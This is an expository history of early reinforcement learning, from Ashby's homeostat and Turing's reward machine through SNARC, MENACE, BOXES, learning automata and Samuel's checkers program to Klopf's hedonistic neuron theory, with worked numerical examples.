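### How long a thousand parts would take

The most serious difficulty was time. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, and on every trial each part has an even chance of finding a setting that works. Ashby compared three ways in which the whole system could succeed:

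| How the parts succeed | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| All on the same trial | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| One after another, each keeping its success | 2,000 |
| In parallel, each keeping its success | about 11 |

In the first case, if even one part fails, all 1,000 start again. The chance that they all succeed together is (1/2)^1000. In the second case, the parts take turns, each starting when the one before it has succeeded, and each needs two trials on average. In the third, about 500 parts succeed on the first trial and stop, followed by about 250 on the second and 125 on the third. After ten trials, about one part is left.

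At one trial a second, the first search would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, the second 33 minutes and the third 11 seconds. (Ashby printed about eight minutes and half a second for the last two because of arithmetic errors that don't affect his argument.) He compared the faster searches to the growth of a crystal, which would never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at once, but forms easily when they can join one at a time.

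A brain with billions of neurons therefore can't work like a large homeostat that must find one setting that puts everything right. If its parts can keep their successes, it will adapt by degrees, as a child does, and can learn one thing without losing another. But a part can keep its success only if something detects that this particular part has succeeded. If the only signal is whether the whole system is good or bad, the system is still in the case shown in the first row of the table. Even a count of how many parts were working would be a great improvement, since the system could then change one part at a time and keep the changes that raised the count.

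The calculation also assumes that the parts don't interfere with one another, and in an animal they often do. Ashby described a learner driver who can just about keep a car in the middle of the road, until an attempt to change gear sends it toward the sidewalk. With practice, the driver learns to change gear without disturbing the steering. Ashby thought the brain's parts must be independent at some times and connected at others, and he spent the rest of the book trying to work out how such a system would adapt.

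## The first machines trained by reward and penalty

Ashby's homeostat learned from punishment alone. In 1948, four years before *Design for a Brain*, Alan Turing sketched a machine that would respond to both pleasure and pain. It would follow a table of what to do in each situation, but some entries would be blank. When it reached a blank, it would pick a random action and enter it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel every tentative entry, and a pleasure signal would make them all permanent, according to the rule Barto quotes from Turing's report.

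How well this works depends on how often the signals come. Suppose ten entries are blank, and each has two options, one of them right. If pleasure or pain follows every choice, the machine needs two tries per entry on average, or twenty in all. If a single signal comes after all ten choices, and it is pleasure only when all ten are right, one wrong choice erases the nine right ones too. The machine then needs 1,024 attempts on average, for the same reason that Ashby's thousand parts could not all succeed at once. Another problem was that pleasure fixed every tentative entry permanently, including any that had not helped to produce it. Turing did not develop the idea much further.

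### SNARC and the first simulated network

In the summer of 1951, Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student in mathematics at Princeton, built a machine that learned from reward. Dean Edmonds, a physics student, helped with the electronics. Minsky recalled in *Building my randomly wired neural network machine* that the design grew out of a theory based on Skinner's work. The machine, called SNARC, had 40 artificial neurons wired together at random and was about as big as a grand piano.

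Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, a filmed interview with Minsky, explains how one of these neurons worked. A volume knob set the probability, from zero to one, that an incoming signal would get through. A signal that got through charged a capacitor, which drained over the next few seconds. When the machine did something its operator liked, the operator pressed a button. This started a motor that pulled a chain running to all 40 knobs. A magnetic clutch connected the chain only to the knobs of neurons that had recently passed a signal, and the more recent the signal, the further the knob turned.

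The capacitor dealt with the delay between act and reward, which any such machine faces. By the time the operator pressed the button, the signals had ended, and only the remaining charge showed which neurons had passed them. Klopf later made a fading record of this kind, which he called eligibility, central to his theory.

Minsky and Edmonds tested SNARC on a maze. The Scientist reports that they called the signals in its network "rats" and rewarded those that headed for a chosen finish, and that the rats made fewer wrong turns over time. Nobody is certain how the two students followed the signals, though they may have watched an arrangement of lights. Minsky remembered that the machine learned slowly and could not learn some things. He soon decided that the theory behind it "wasn't good enough."

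One weakness of the design was that if 20 of the 40 neurons had fired just before a reward, the chain turned up all 20 knobs, whether or not those neurons had helped. Minsky himself complained that such networks had no sense of expectation. His 1954 thesis, *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain-model problem*, still had reinforcement in its title, but much of his interest had moved to machines that form hypotheses and test them by prediction. In *My PhD thesis on learning machines*, Minsky (2011) doubted that anyone had ever followed up the ideas in its 300 or 400 pages, because he never published it. He said in another Web of Stories interview that by the time he finished the thesis, he had decided to work on symbolic reasoning instead.

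Also in 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a reward-trained network on a digital computer. According to Barto, its units behaved very much like the pleasure-seeking neurons that Klopf would propose almost two decades later. But Farley and Clark ended their paper hoping that such networks could learn to classify patterns, and their next paper, in 1955, was entirely about pattern classification, a task for supervised learning, which needs no reward.

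### MENACE and its beads

Donald Michie, a British scientist who had known Turing from wartime codebreaking, built his learning machine out of matchboxes. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, played tic-tac-toe and always moved first. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, counted 287 different positions that the first player can face, treating rotations and reflections as the same. Each position had its own matchbox, with a drawing of the position on the front and colored beads inside, each color standing for an empty square.

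To find the machine's move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the color of the first bead to reach the front determined the square. After a win, the operator added three more beads of the color drawn to each box used in the game. After a draw, which Michie considered a good result against a human, the operator added one more to each. After a defeat, the operator removed the drawn bead from each.

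The boxes for the first move started with four beads of each color, those for the second with three, those for the third with two and those for the fourth with one. (Chalkdust's *Menace* points out that the fifth move needs no box, because only one square is left.) An empty board offers three different moves, a corner, a side or the center, so the first box started with 12 beads. The table compares this box with a fourth-move box that also offers three moves, showing the chance that MENACE will repeat its move the next time it meets the same position.

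| Box | At the start | After a win | After a draw | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 4 in 12 (33%) | 7 in 15 (47%) | 5 in 13 (38%) | 3 in 11 (27%) |
| Fourth move | 1 in 3 (33%) | 4 in 6 (67%) | 2 in 4 (50%) | 0 in 2 (0%) |

One defeat permanently rules out the fourth move MENACE played but removes only one of the four beads for its first. Michie wanted this, because the last choice before a defeat is more likely to be to blame than one made at the start. If MENACE opens well in the center and then loses through a bad fourth move, the opening can regain its lost bead in later games.

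Michie also had a Pegasus 2 computer simulate the scheme, with the program playing both sides at about a game a second. The program stored odds instead of beads. For example, a move with a probability of 2/5 had odds of 2 to 3, and a win that doubled the odds to 4 to 3 raised the probability to 4/7. When both sides learned, they played almost like experts after a few hundred games. When one side learned against an opponent that moved at random, it improved but never became infallible. Michie attributed this to rewards and penalties that were too strong, which made the program settle on some bad moves too early and never fully discard them.

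His next change was to the meaning of a reward. A draw is good news for a player who usually loses and bad news for one who usually wins, so Michie began to measure each result against the average of past results. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1, the program multiplied the odds of each move it had made by

M^(v − μ)

where v is the value of the result, μ is the recent average and M is a number above 1 that is larger for moves near the end of the game. Let M be 2. If the average is −0.5, a draw multiplies the odds by about 1.41. If the average is 0.5, the same draw multiplies them by about 0.71, which is a punishment. For a player that always wins, another win multiplies the odds by 1 and changes nothing.

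Nine years later Rescorla and Wagner gave surprise the same role in their equation for animal learning. But Michie's average was cruder than the expectations in their model because it covered whole games. A player that usually won would be punished for a draw even if it had recovered from a nearly lost position.

### BOXES and the falling pole

Noughts and crosses has few enough positions to give each its own matchbox, but the position of a moving object varies continuously, so no collection of matchboxes could cover every case. In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers overcame this problem with BOXES, a system that learned to balance a pole on a cart. The cart ran on a track of fixed length, and at regular intervals its motor had to push at full force either left or right. The system received four measurements: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle was changing.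 Its only other input was a signal when the pole fell or the cart ran off the end of the track.

Michie and Chambers divided the position into three grades, the speed into three, the angle into six and its rate of change into three. Each of the 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations was a box. Each box kept estimates of how long the system would last after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it chose the push with the longer estimate. It then used the time until the next failure to update the estimate for the push it had made.

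Suppose that in one box, pushing left has led to failure after 40 steps and after 60, and pushing right has led to failure after 70. If the estimates are plain averages, the motor pushes right, because the average for right is 70 and the average for left is 50. This time the pole falls after 10 steps. The average for right drops to 40, so the next time the cart and pole are in that condition, the motor pushes left.

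Every failure produced the same signal, with no indication of which push had caused it. BOXES turned this signal into a graded score by counting the steps from each box's action to the failure. If the pole fell at step 80, a box that had acted at step 5 recorded a 75, and one that had acted at step 78 recorded a 2. The second box may have acted when the pole was already past saving, but its low score mattered little because BOXES compared left only with right in the same box, and both would score low in a hopeless position. The first box's score was a bigger problem because it depended on what all the later boxes did, so a good early push could get a poor score while those boxes were still learning.

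The homeostat, too, learned only from failures, but it kept no record of how long a setting had lasted, so it could not rank one failure above another. BOXES kept such a record and could improve even while it was still failing every time. It also retained what it had learned about one situation when it moved to another, which Ashby had admitted his machine could not do. Lasting 1,000 steps was better than lasting 900, so the goal of BOXES was to maximize a quantity, even though it learned only from failures.

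Michie had also worked on a programming technique that saves the result of a calculation so the computer need not repeat it, and Barto notes that he was well aware of its connection with trial-and-error learning. Both save the results of earlier work, but a saved sum stays correct, whereas the estimates in a box keep changing as learning continues in the other boxes. The boxes were also strictly separate, so what the system learned in one did not carry over to the next. Two slightly different angles might share a box and always get the same push. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson returned to the same task in 1983 with a system that learned to predict failure before it happened.

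### Learning automata

MENACE and BOXES kept a separate record for each situation. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician M. L. Tsetlin studied learners that had no information about their situation. A learning automaton, in its simplest form, has a list of actions and a probability for each. It picks an action by chance and then receives a reward or a penalty. A reward raises the probability of that action and lowers the probabilities of the others, and a penalty does the opposite.

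Suppose an automaton has two actions. A brings a reward 80 percent of the time and B 40 percent, but the automaton does not know these rates at the start. Choosing each action half the time would bring a reward 60 percent of the time, and Tsetlin called an automaton *expedient* if it did better than that. If each reward moves the probability of the chosen action a tenth of the way toward 1, and each penalty moves it a tenth of the way toward 0, the probability of choosing A will hover around 0.75, where the upward and downward moves cancel out on average. The automaton will then receive a reward about 70 percent of the time, which makes it expedient, although always choosing A would bring a reward 80 percent of the time.

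A still brings a penalty one time in five, and each penalty pushes the automaton back toward B. If the automaton ignores penalties and adjusts its probabilities only after rewards, it drifts toward A on average, whatever its current probability of choosing A. With small enough steps, it will almost always end up choosing A. With large steps, a few lucky rewards for B can move it to B and keep it there, which is close to what Michie thought had gone wrong in his simulation.

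An automaton of this type suits problems that have one best action, but the can-collecting robot's best action depends on its battery. If the robot can't sense its battery and chooses at random in fixed proportions, it does best by searching three quarters of the time, which brings in an average of 1.125 cans per step. A robot that reads its battery and alternates averages 1.5. Both robots are rewarded in the same way, and the extra third comes entirely from the battery reading, which is neither good nor bad in itself.

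### Credit assignment

Minsky returned to learning from reward in 1961, in a survey of artificial intelligence, and named its main difficulty the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess or checkers ends in clear success or failure, but only after a vast number of decisions. If a million decisions went into a win, a machine could give each a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this worked only when the decisions were largely independent, and that machines built this way could solve only easy problems. Allen Newell, a pioneer of programs that reason with symbols, doubted that "win, lose or draw" carried enough information for a program to learn anything from whole games in a reasonable time.

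Minsky's example of failure was a program by Richard Friedberg that was meant to learn to write other programs. It produced 64 instructions at random, ran them and checked whether they had done some very simple task, such as combining two bits. A success made each of the 64 instructions more likely to appear in the same place again. The program learned a few tasks, but it took about 1,000 times as long as picking instructions purely by chance would have. Friedberg's rule gave credit to instructions one at a time, but an instruction is rarely good or bad by itself, since it works only as part of a group.

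MENACE avoided this problem because it made only three or four real choices in a game, and its bead counts were set so that a loss most affected the last one. For harder problems, Minsky favored breaking the task into subgoals and rewarding the machine as it achieved each one. He also suggested adding a device that would learn, by Pavlovian conditioning, which signals usually came before a reward, and would then issue its own rewards when those signals appeared, as in Hull's secondary reinforcement. Such a machine might eventually be able to do without its trainer. But Minsky also saw that signals that had become rewarding could make further signals rewarding, until the machine was rewarding itself for things that were no longer useful.

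### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already found a way for a program to learn from every move without waiting for the end of the game. His checkers program, which he described in 1959, scored each position with a weighted sum of board features, such as the number of pieces each side had. It looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backward, assuming that it would always pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

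Suppose the program has two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The first move leads to positions worth 9 or 2, and the second to positions worth 7 or 5. The opponent would pick the reply with the lower score, leaving 2 after the first move or 5 after the second, so the program chooses the second move, and the present position is worth 5. If the scoring formula had given the present position only 3, that score was too low by 2. The program can now adjust its weights to bring the two figures closer together without needing the result of the game.

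Samuel's aim, as Barto quotes him, was to make the score of the current position "look like" the score at the end of the most likely line of play. The program corrects errors in its predictions, but the target comes from its own later estimate rather than from a teacher. Looking ahead makes that estimate better informed, though it can still be wrong.

A program that only makes its scores agree with one another can succeed by scoring every position as zero, without learning anything about checkers. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight for having more pieces than the opponent, so the other weights had to adjust to that one. His program's goal was therefore to get ahead in pieces. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program with this kind of goal could take pieces and still lose the game, but in checkers a lead in pieces is closely correlated with winning. By 1961 Minsky considered Samuel's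 program the outstanding example of one that could play a game as well as an average person.

### How error correction passed for learning from reward

The best-known learning machines of the period did not learn from reward at all. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, and the Adaline, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced in 1960, were networks of adjustable units that learned to classify patterns. Each unit multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. After each example, the Widrow-Hoff rule changed every weight by

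Δw = η(d − y)x

where x is the input on that connection, y is the unit's output, d is the output it should have given and η (eta) sets the speed of learning. Suppose that two inputs are both 1, their weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and the right output is 1. The unit produces 0.4, so the error is 0.6. With η at 0.25, each weight rises by 0.15 and the output becomes 0.7. Rescorla and Wagner's equation is essentially the same rule, with λ in place of d and the combined strength of the signals in place of y.

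If the unit produced an output of 0.4 and received a reward of 0.6, it would have to try another output and compare the rewards to find a better one.

The difference is easy to overlook when a machine has only two possible answers. When a perceptron sorts letters into A and not-A, an error signal also identifies the right answer, because only one other answer exists. BOXES also had two choices, left and right, but a fall after a push to the left did not show that right would have been better, since a push to the right might have brought the pole down sooner. Similarly, Tsetlin's automaton could receive a penalty for the better of its two actions.

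Even when a perceptron receives only an error signal from outside, its training requires known right answers, because the error is calculated by subtracting the right answer from the perceptron's answer. The designer could instead feed it the right answers directly and have it do the subtraction itself, and it would learn exactly as before. The designers of BOXES could not do this, because they had no list of correct pushes for the cart.

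Barto argues that researchers who set out to study trial and error ended up studying error correction without noticing, partly because both names contain the word "error". Widrow and Hoff compared their method to a boss who uses trial and error to get a better worker, although their rule depends on knowing the right output. Farley and Clark's move from reward to pattern classification also fits this account.

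The confusion can't be the whole explanation, because Minsky understood the difference and still doubted that gradual, statistical learning should have a central place in artificial intelligence. He thought an intelligent machine should be able to learn something definite from a single experience. Many others turned to symbolic programs for similar reasons. Some control engineers kept working with reward. In 1973 Widrow and two colleagues published a study of what they called "learning with a critic," in which the machine had no right answers to learn from, though Barto calls the study an isolated foray.

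## Klopf's theory that neurons seek their own reward

In March 1972, a year before Widrow's study of learning with a critic, Klopf, a postdoctoral researcher at an Air Force laboratory near Boston, proposed a theory of intelligence centered on reward. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972), he argued that every neuron seeks its own reward, and that an animal's behavior is a by-product of billions of neurons doing so.

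### From societies to neurons

Klopf began by comparing brains with societies. Each is a network made mostly of one kind of part, and each part receives messages from many others and sends messages to many. Both networks learn and spread what they know across many members. They keep working as individual members die, and they often recover from heavier losses, such as a head wound or the bombing of a city. Klopf noticed that people find this less impressive in a society because they think they know how it happens. The survivors look after themselves in their new circumstances, and so take over the work of the dead. He wondered whether neurons might do the same.

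Klopf assumed that neurons adapt individually, as people in a society do, without anyone reorganizing the whole from outside. Like Ashby, he thought that genes could not specify all the connections in a brain, so each cell would have to set its own connections according to what happened around it.

Klopf still needed to say what a neuron was trying to achieve. He reasoned that nervous systems are equivalent to social systems, so a neuron is equivalent to a person. Aristotle held that happiness is the goal of all human action, which Klopf took to mean that a person is a hedonist, pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. He concluded that a neuron must be a hedonist too.

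This argument fails as a proof. Aristotle used "happiness" to mean a life lived well, not a quantity of pleasure, and two networks can look alike on a large scale even if their parts work differently. Klopf admitted that the reasoning was less than rigorous and said he would not have pursued it further without experimental support. But he drew from it a hypothesis that he could state in physical terms.

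A resting neuron has a steady voltage across its membrane. Other neurons send it signals through junctions called synapses. Excitatory signals move the voltage toward the level at which the neuron fires (depolarization), and inhibitory signals move it away from that level (hyperpolarization). Klopf equated depolarization with pleasure and hyperpolarization with pain. He defined "seeking" a goal as using feedback to move toward a particular state, so a neuron can seek excitation in his sense without wanting anything.

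### What the neuron maximizes

In Klopf's model, input *i* brings impulses at a rate fᵢ, and its synapse has a weight wᵢ, positive if the synapse is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when the weighted sum reaches a threshold θ (theta):

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ ≥ θ

The units in a perceptron worked in much the same way. Klopf's addition was a quantity for the neuron to maximize over any stretch of time:

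μ = D − H

D is the total depolarization during that time and H is the total hyperpolarization, both measured from the resting voltage. If the voltage is 0.5 above rest at one moment, 0.2 above at the next, then 0.3 below, and finally at rest, D is 0.7, H is 0.3 and μ is 0.4.

Klopf's theory makes the neuron's goal a single number, so pleasure can offset pain. A neuron that receives 10 units of excitation and 6 of inhibition does better than one that receives 3 of excitation and no inhibition. Ashby's animal, by contrast, had to keep each essential variable within its own limits. McCulloch and Pitts had doubted that such separate ends had any common measure, but Klopf was in effect proposing one.

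Klopf coined the term "heterostat", in contrast to "homeostat", for a system that uses feedback to push a variable toward its maximum. He expected that living things would rarely or never reach the maximum, and that it would shift as their surroundings changed.

A neuron could easily raise μ by turning its excitatory weights up to their upper limits and its inhibitory weights down to zero, since the same inputs would then give it more pleasure. Klopf excluded this solution because such a neuron would learn nothing about its surroundings. The definition of μ allows it, but the learning rules prevent it by letting a weight change only after the neuron has fired, in a way that depends on what happens next.

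### Three rules for changing a synapse

The rules apply Skinner's account of conditioning to a single cell. The active inputs are the situation, firing is the response, and whatever reaches the neuron over the next few seconds is the reward or punishment. Klopf stated them roughly as follows:

1. When a neuron fires, every synapse that was active in the build-up to firing becomes eligible to change.
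2. If depolarization follows, the eligible excitatory synapses become stronger.
3. If hyperpolarization follows, the eligible inhibitory synapses become stronger, so their weights become more negative.

Klopf took the size of each change to be roughly k|P|, where k is a constant and P is the polarization that follows, positive for depolarization and negative for hyperpolarization.

For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 and a threshold of 0.6. If all three inputs are active at a rate of 1, the weighted sum is 0.7 and the neuron fires. If k is 0.1 and a depolarization or hyperpolarization of 0.5 then arrives through other synapses, each eligible weight of the relevant kind (excitatory or inhibitory) changes by 0.05.

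| | Excitatory weights | Inhibitory weight | Sum for the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 and 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| After +0.5 | 0.65 and 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| After −0.5 | 0.60 and 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.65 |

The reward moves the sum twice as far as the punishment because two excitatory synapses were active and only one inhibitory synapse was. The punished neuron still fires, since 0.65 is above the threshold. A second punishment lowers the sum to 0.60, which is just enough to fire, and a third lowers it to 0.55, so the neuron stops responding to this pattern. Further punishment has no effect because a neuron that doesn't fire makes no synapse eligible.

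Klopf used this to explain habituation, in which animals stop reacting to a repeated sound or sight. A slightly different sound often brings the reaction back. On his account, inhibition grows only until it narrowly outweighs excitation, so a small change in the pattern can reverse the balance. In the example, if the inhibitory input arrives at four fifths of its usual rate, the sum rises from 0.55 to 0.66 and the neuron fires again.

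Under these rules, weights can only grow. A neuron that starts with a sum of 0.70 and is first rewarded and then punished by the same amount ends with a sum of 0.75. Klopf listed twelve versions of the model, some of which let synapses weaken, and thought his main argument would hold whichever was right. He liked the growth-only version partly because it might explain why brains become less adaptable with age.

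Klopf based the timing on Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal works best about 400 milliseconds before the food or shock and has no effect when the two coincide or are more than a few seconds apart. He supposed that a synapse's eligibility follows a similar course, so that a reward has the greatest effect about 400 milliseconds after the neuron fires. SNARC's capacitors had kept a similar record, but its most recently active connections always changed the most. Klopf placed the record at each synapse, so that a reward could reach the whole cell and still change only the connections that had taken part in the firing.

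Klopf added a condition, which he called zerosetting, that a synapse can't change if it was active both before the neuron fired and during the reward or punishment that followed. Without this condition, a constant input could help the neuron fire, supply the depolarization that followed, and grow stronger through repetition alone. Suppose the +0.5 in the example comes from the second input, which has a weight of 0.5 and becomes active again 400 milliseconds later. Zerosetting keeps that synapse from changing, so only the first one grows, and the sum rises to 0.75 instead of 0.80.

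Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton spent the late 1970s studying the theory under an Air Force contract. In their final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), they objected that most neurons probably fire more than once every 400 milliseconds, in which case zerosetting would leave their synapses very rarely eligible.

### Inputs that can also reward

In the zerosetting example, the second input helped make the neuron fire and then rewarded it. Klopf thought any input could do both, an arrangement called generalized reinforcement. Earlier networks that learned from reward had used specialized reinforcement, in which reward arrives through a separate channel, as it did when SNARC's operator pressed a button. Klopf objected that this separated the teacher too sharply from everything else. In his theory, a neuron's reward could come from the sense organs, another neuron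 or a part of the brain that specializes in rewarding the rest, and the neuron didn't need to distinguish between these sources.

Generalized reinforcement also lets a sight that rewards one turn in a maze act as the cue for the next turn. Klopf suggested that animals build up long sequences of behavior in this way.

It also means learning changes what counts as a reward. If the second synapse's weight later grows from 0.50 to 0.55, a signal arriving there will produce more depolarization than before, and so a larger reward. Hull's secondary reinforcement would then have a counterpart inside a single cell. Barto and Sutton thought the neuron's ability to change its own preferences was an important part of the theory, but they did not feel they understood it well enough to analyze.

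The same voltage determines whether the neuron fires and serves as its measure of reward and punishment, so the two roles can interfere. A strong punishment also makes the neuron less likely to respond to the next input, even if it should respond. Klopf thought he saw this interference in people who behave inappropriately just after a great disappointment.

### Goals for the parts before the whole

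Network designers usually started with what the whole system should do and then worked out what each part had to do. Klopf pointed out that this becomes hard in a network with several layers. When the output is wrong, the designer has to determine what each inner unit should have done, and most of those units affect the output only indirectly. The perceptron's rule could do this for a single layer. Klopf instead started with the parts, giving each a goal it could measure for itself, and then asked what the whole system would do.

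Ashby's calculation with a thousand parts had shown how much faster a system adapts if each part can recognize and keep its own successes. Klopf's neuron can recognize success from its own voltage. But success for the neuron means getting excited, which may not help the animal. The neuron's success matches the animal's only if the brain excites its cells when the animal does well.

Klopf gave this job to the limbic system and hypothalamus, deep in the brain. He proposed that they send excitation to the rest of the brain when variables such as temperature or blood sugar are moving toward their proper values, inhibition when they are moving away, and nothing once they get there. On this theory, evolution sets the goal in two ways, by making neurons that seek excitation and by determining which variables in the body control its supply.

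### Experiments on single neurons

The best support for the theory came from experiments in which physiologists passed weak currents through the brains of animals. Klopf reasoned that a depolarizing current should reward neurons each time they fire. In 1953 the Soviet physiologist Rusinov applied such a current to a rabbit's motor cortex. Lights and sounds that previously had no effect began to make the rabbit's limbs move, and kept doing so for up to half an hour after he switched the current off. Stimuli that the rabbit had not responded to while the current was on still had no effect afterward.

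In 1964, Lynn Bindman, Olof Lippold and J. W. T. Redfearn worked on a smaller scale, using an electrode that affected at most about five neurons in a rat's cortex. After five to ten minutes of depolarizing current, the neurons fired faster for up to five hours. A current in the opposite direction left them firing more slowly. The depolarizing current was too weak to make a neuron fire by itself, which was consistent with Klopf's view that the current had rewarded neurons for firing in response to other inputs.

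However, a current that stays on for minutes is present before, during and after each firing, so these results don't show that what happens after a firing matters. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse grows stronger when it repeatedly helps make a neuron fire, even without a reward afterwards. Depolarized neurons fire more, so Hebb's rule could also explain why their synapses became stronger.

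Studies by Jan Bureš and Olga Burešová came closer to testing the theory because they gave rats a signal, either a sound or a touch, before passing current into a neuron through the recording electrode. They studied nearly 250 neurons. Of those that changed their behavior, only about half did so as Klopf's theory predicted. In the other half, depolarization acted as a punishment and hyperpolarization as a reward. Klopf suggested that the brain might contain a second type of neuron, which seeks inhibition, or that the artificial current had distorted the results. He then developed the theory as if all neurons sought excitation.

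Klopf also used evidence from epilepsy. Freezing a small patch of an animal's cortex can produce seizure activity there, and a matching patch on the other side of the brain soon becomes overactive too. In rabbits, the second patch stays overactive if the experimenter removes the first after about a week, but not if the experimenter removes it sooner. Klopf took this to mean that a week of excitation from the first patch had strengthened synapses in the second. Zerosetting implied that this excitation could not strengthen the synapses that carried it, so the second patch should also need other inputs to become independent. Frank Morrell had found that when he cut those other inputs, the second patch never did.

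Conditioning experiments support the theory less than they seem to. Klopf said the theory predicts no learning when a signal and food arrive at the same time, as experimenters find. But he had taken the timing of his neurons from those experiments, so the agreement doesn't test the theory. He also had no direct evidence that a single neuron learns from what happens after it fires.

Barto and Sutton were sympathetic to the theory but considered its biological support "at best, circumstantial." Klopf was also cautious when he expanded the theory into a book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*, in 1982. In the preface, partly reprinted in a computing bulletin's notice, *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983), he says that the book is far from demonstrating the theory's validity and that difficult experiments on neurons would have to come first.

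Klopf also believed, though such experiments could not show it, that a depolarized neuron is literally a small piece of pleasure and a hyperpolarized one a small piece of pain. He thought a person's conscious state is the combined pattern of these pieces in a region running through the midbrain and thalamus, and he guessed that electromagnetic fields might join them together. The learning rules do not depend on these claims, since they would work the same way in a circuit that felt nothing.

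### From neurons to nations

Klopf then applied his theory to societies, where he had started. He thought it plausible that if all the parts of a system seek the same goal, the whole would seek it too. He concluded that groups of neurons, whole brains, families, neighborhoods, cities, regions and nations are all heterostats, one inside another. In his account, a society seeks to maximize the total pleasure of its members, with pain counted as negative.

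That inference is unsafe. If everyone in a theater stands up to see better, nobody sees better, and everyone is less comfortable. Klopf partly allowed for this by distinguishing two kinds of heterostat. He compared an integrated heterostat, in which whatever is best for each part is also best for the whole, to a perfect democracy. In a limited heterostat, one part controls the others and maximizes its own pleasure, as in a dictatorship. He classed the brain as a limited heterostat, controlled by the region he held to be the seat of consciousness. So even in his theory, the brain doesn't maximize the pleasure of all its neurons.

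Altruism is hard to explain if everyone is a hedonist, as Klopf's theory holds. He suggested that the limbic system is bad at telling oneself from other people, so seeing someone else injured inhibits the brain much as one's own injury would. He pointed out that a bomber pilot can kill people he might be unable to kill face to face, and that people find it harder to kill a monkey than a fish. These observations fit ordinary sympathy as well as they fit his suggestion.

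He also drew political advice from the comparison. He said that governments rely almost entirely on punishment, and that public services don't work as rewards because citizens generally receive them however they behave. He recommended more rewards and less central planning, and thought that nations might one day form a single world society if each had enough to gain from it. His only support for any of this was everyday observation and the analogy with brains.

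### Regulating and maximizing

Klopf mainly argued against the view that living things aim for a steady state. He quoted Ashby, who thought this was the goal of "a great deal, if not all" of normal adult behavior. In an interview after the Turing Award (*Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Communications of the ACM), Barto recalled that this idea dominated biological thinking at the time. He also recalled Minsky's remark that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing.

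Klopf accepted that animals keep their temperature and blood sugar steady, but he treated this as a means of getting excitation. Because the limbic system supplies excitation when the body moves toward balance, an animal that seeks excitation will look after its body. It will also look for new sensations, because most sensations excite the brain but habituation weakens familiar ones. Klopf explained curiosity this way. Curiosity is harder to explain if an animal has no reason to act once variables such as temperature are within their limits.

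A defender of Ashby could reply that stimulation is another essential variable, with boredom below its lower limit and distress above its upper one. Some of Klopf's material supports this reply. He accepted that any stimulus becomes painful if it is intense enough. If all of a brain's neurons got as much excitation as possible, the brain would have a seizure. In the preface that *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* reprints, Klopf says that neurons pursue excitation within limits that normally prevent epilepsy, so the maximizer in his theory also depends on some regulation.

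Barto and Sutton sided with Klopf, arguing more generally that error correction is a special case of extremum search. If a room should be at 20 degrees, the score can be the negative of the squared error, which is −9 at 17 degrees and 0 at 20. A system that can find the highest score can therefore also find the target, though less efficiently, because a score of −9 doesn't show whether the room is at 17 degrees or 23.

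The reverse doesn't hold. A thermostat works because its designer knew that more heating makes a room warmer. Suppose that opening a stove's air vent warms the room up to the halfway point, but opening it further cools the room. A thermostat that opens the vent whenever the room is too cold works below halfway. Above halfway, it will make the room colder and respond by opening the vent further. A system that tried different settings and compared the results could find the best one.

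This establishes which kind of problem is more general, but Barto and Sutton said that which kind is more basic in nature is another question. They gave the example of bacteria that swim in straight lines and occasionally tumble, which changes their direction. A bacterium tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it tends to end up where the concentration is highest, although nothing in the cell specifies a target concentration. They conceded that bacteria might maximize in this way to keep their food intake within acceptable limits. But they doubted that regulation always comes first, because animals compete for scarce resources, and one that stops once it has enough may lose to one that keeps looking for more.

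In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed how far the two views can be reconciled. In their homeostatic theory of reward, described earlier, the reward for each step is the amount by which it reduces the body's distance from its ideal state. Klopf's limbic system had worked in nearly the same way. If d₀ is the distance at the start, d₁ the distance one step later and so on, the return is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

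The animal can't change d₀, so as long as γ is below 1, it gets the highest return by keeping the later distances as small as possible. Without discounting (γ = 1), an animal that cooled by one degree and warmed up again would lose 1 and then regain 1, leaving its return unchanged, but with γ at 0.9 it would regain only 0.9.

An observer therefore can't tell from behavior alone whether an animal is regulating its body or maximizing a reward of this kind. One can also try to describe maximizing as regulating, by giving the can-collecting robot a target of a billion cans and calling the shortfall an error. But the robot would never reach the target, and it couldn't tell from the size of the shortfall whether to search or recharge. It would still have to compare the results of different actions, as a maximizer does.

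The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference gives the opposite account, in which reward is unnecessary. It holds that an organism carries a model of the sensations it expects and acts to keep surprising ones rare. On this view, the body expects to be at 37°C, and shivering brings its temperature into line with that expectation. In 2009 Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel applied the theory to a standard test of reinforcement learning, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Their simulated driver received no reward. It first learned in an altered landscape that led it to expect to be at the target position, then acted in the normal landscape to fulfil that expectation.

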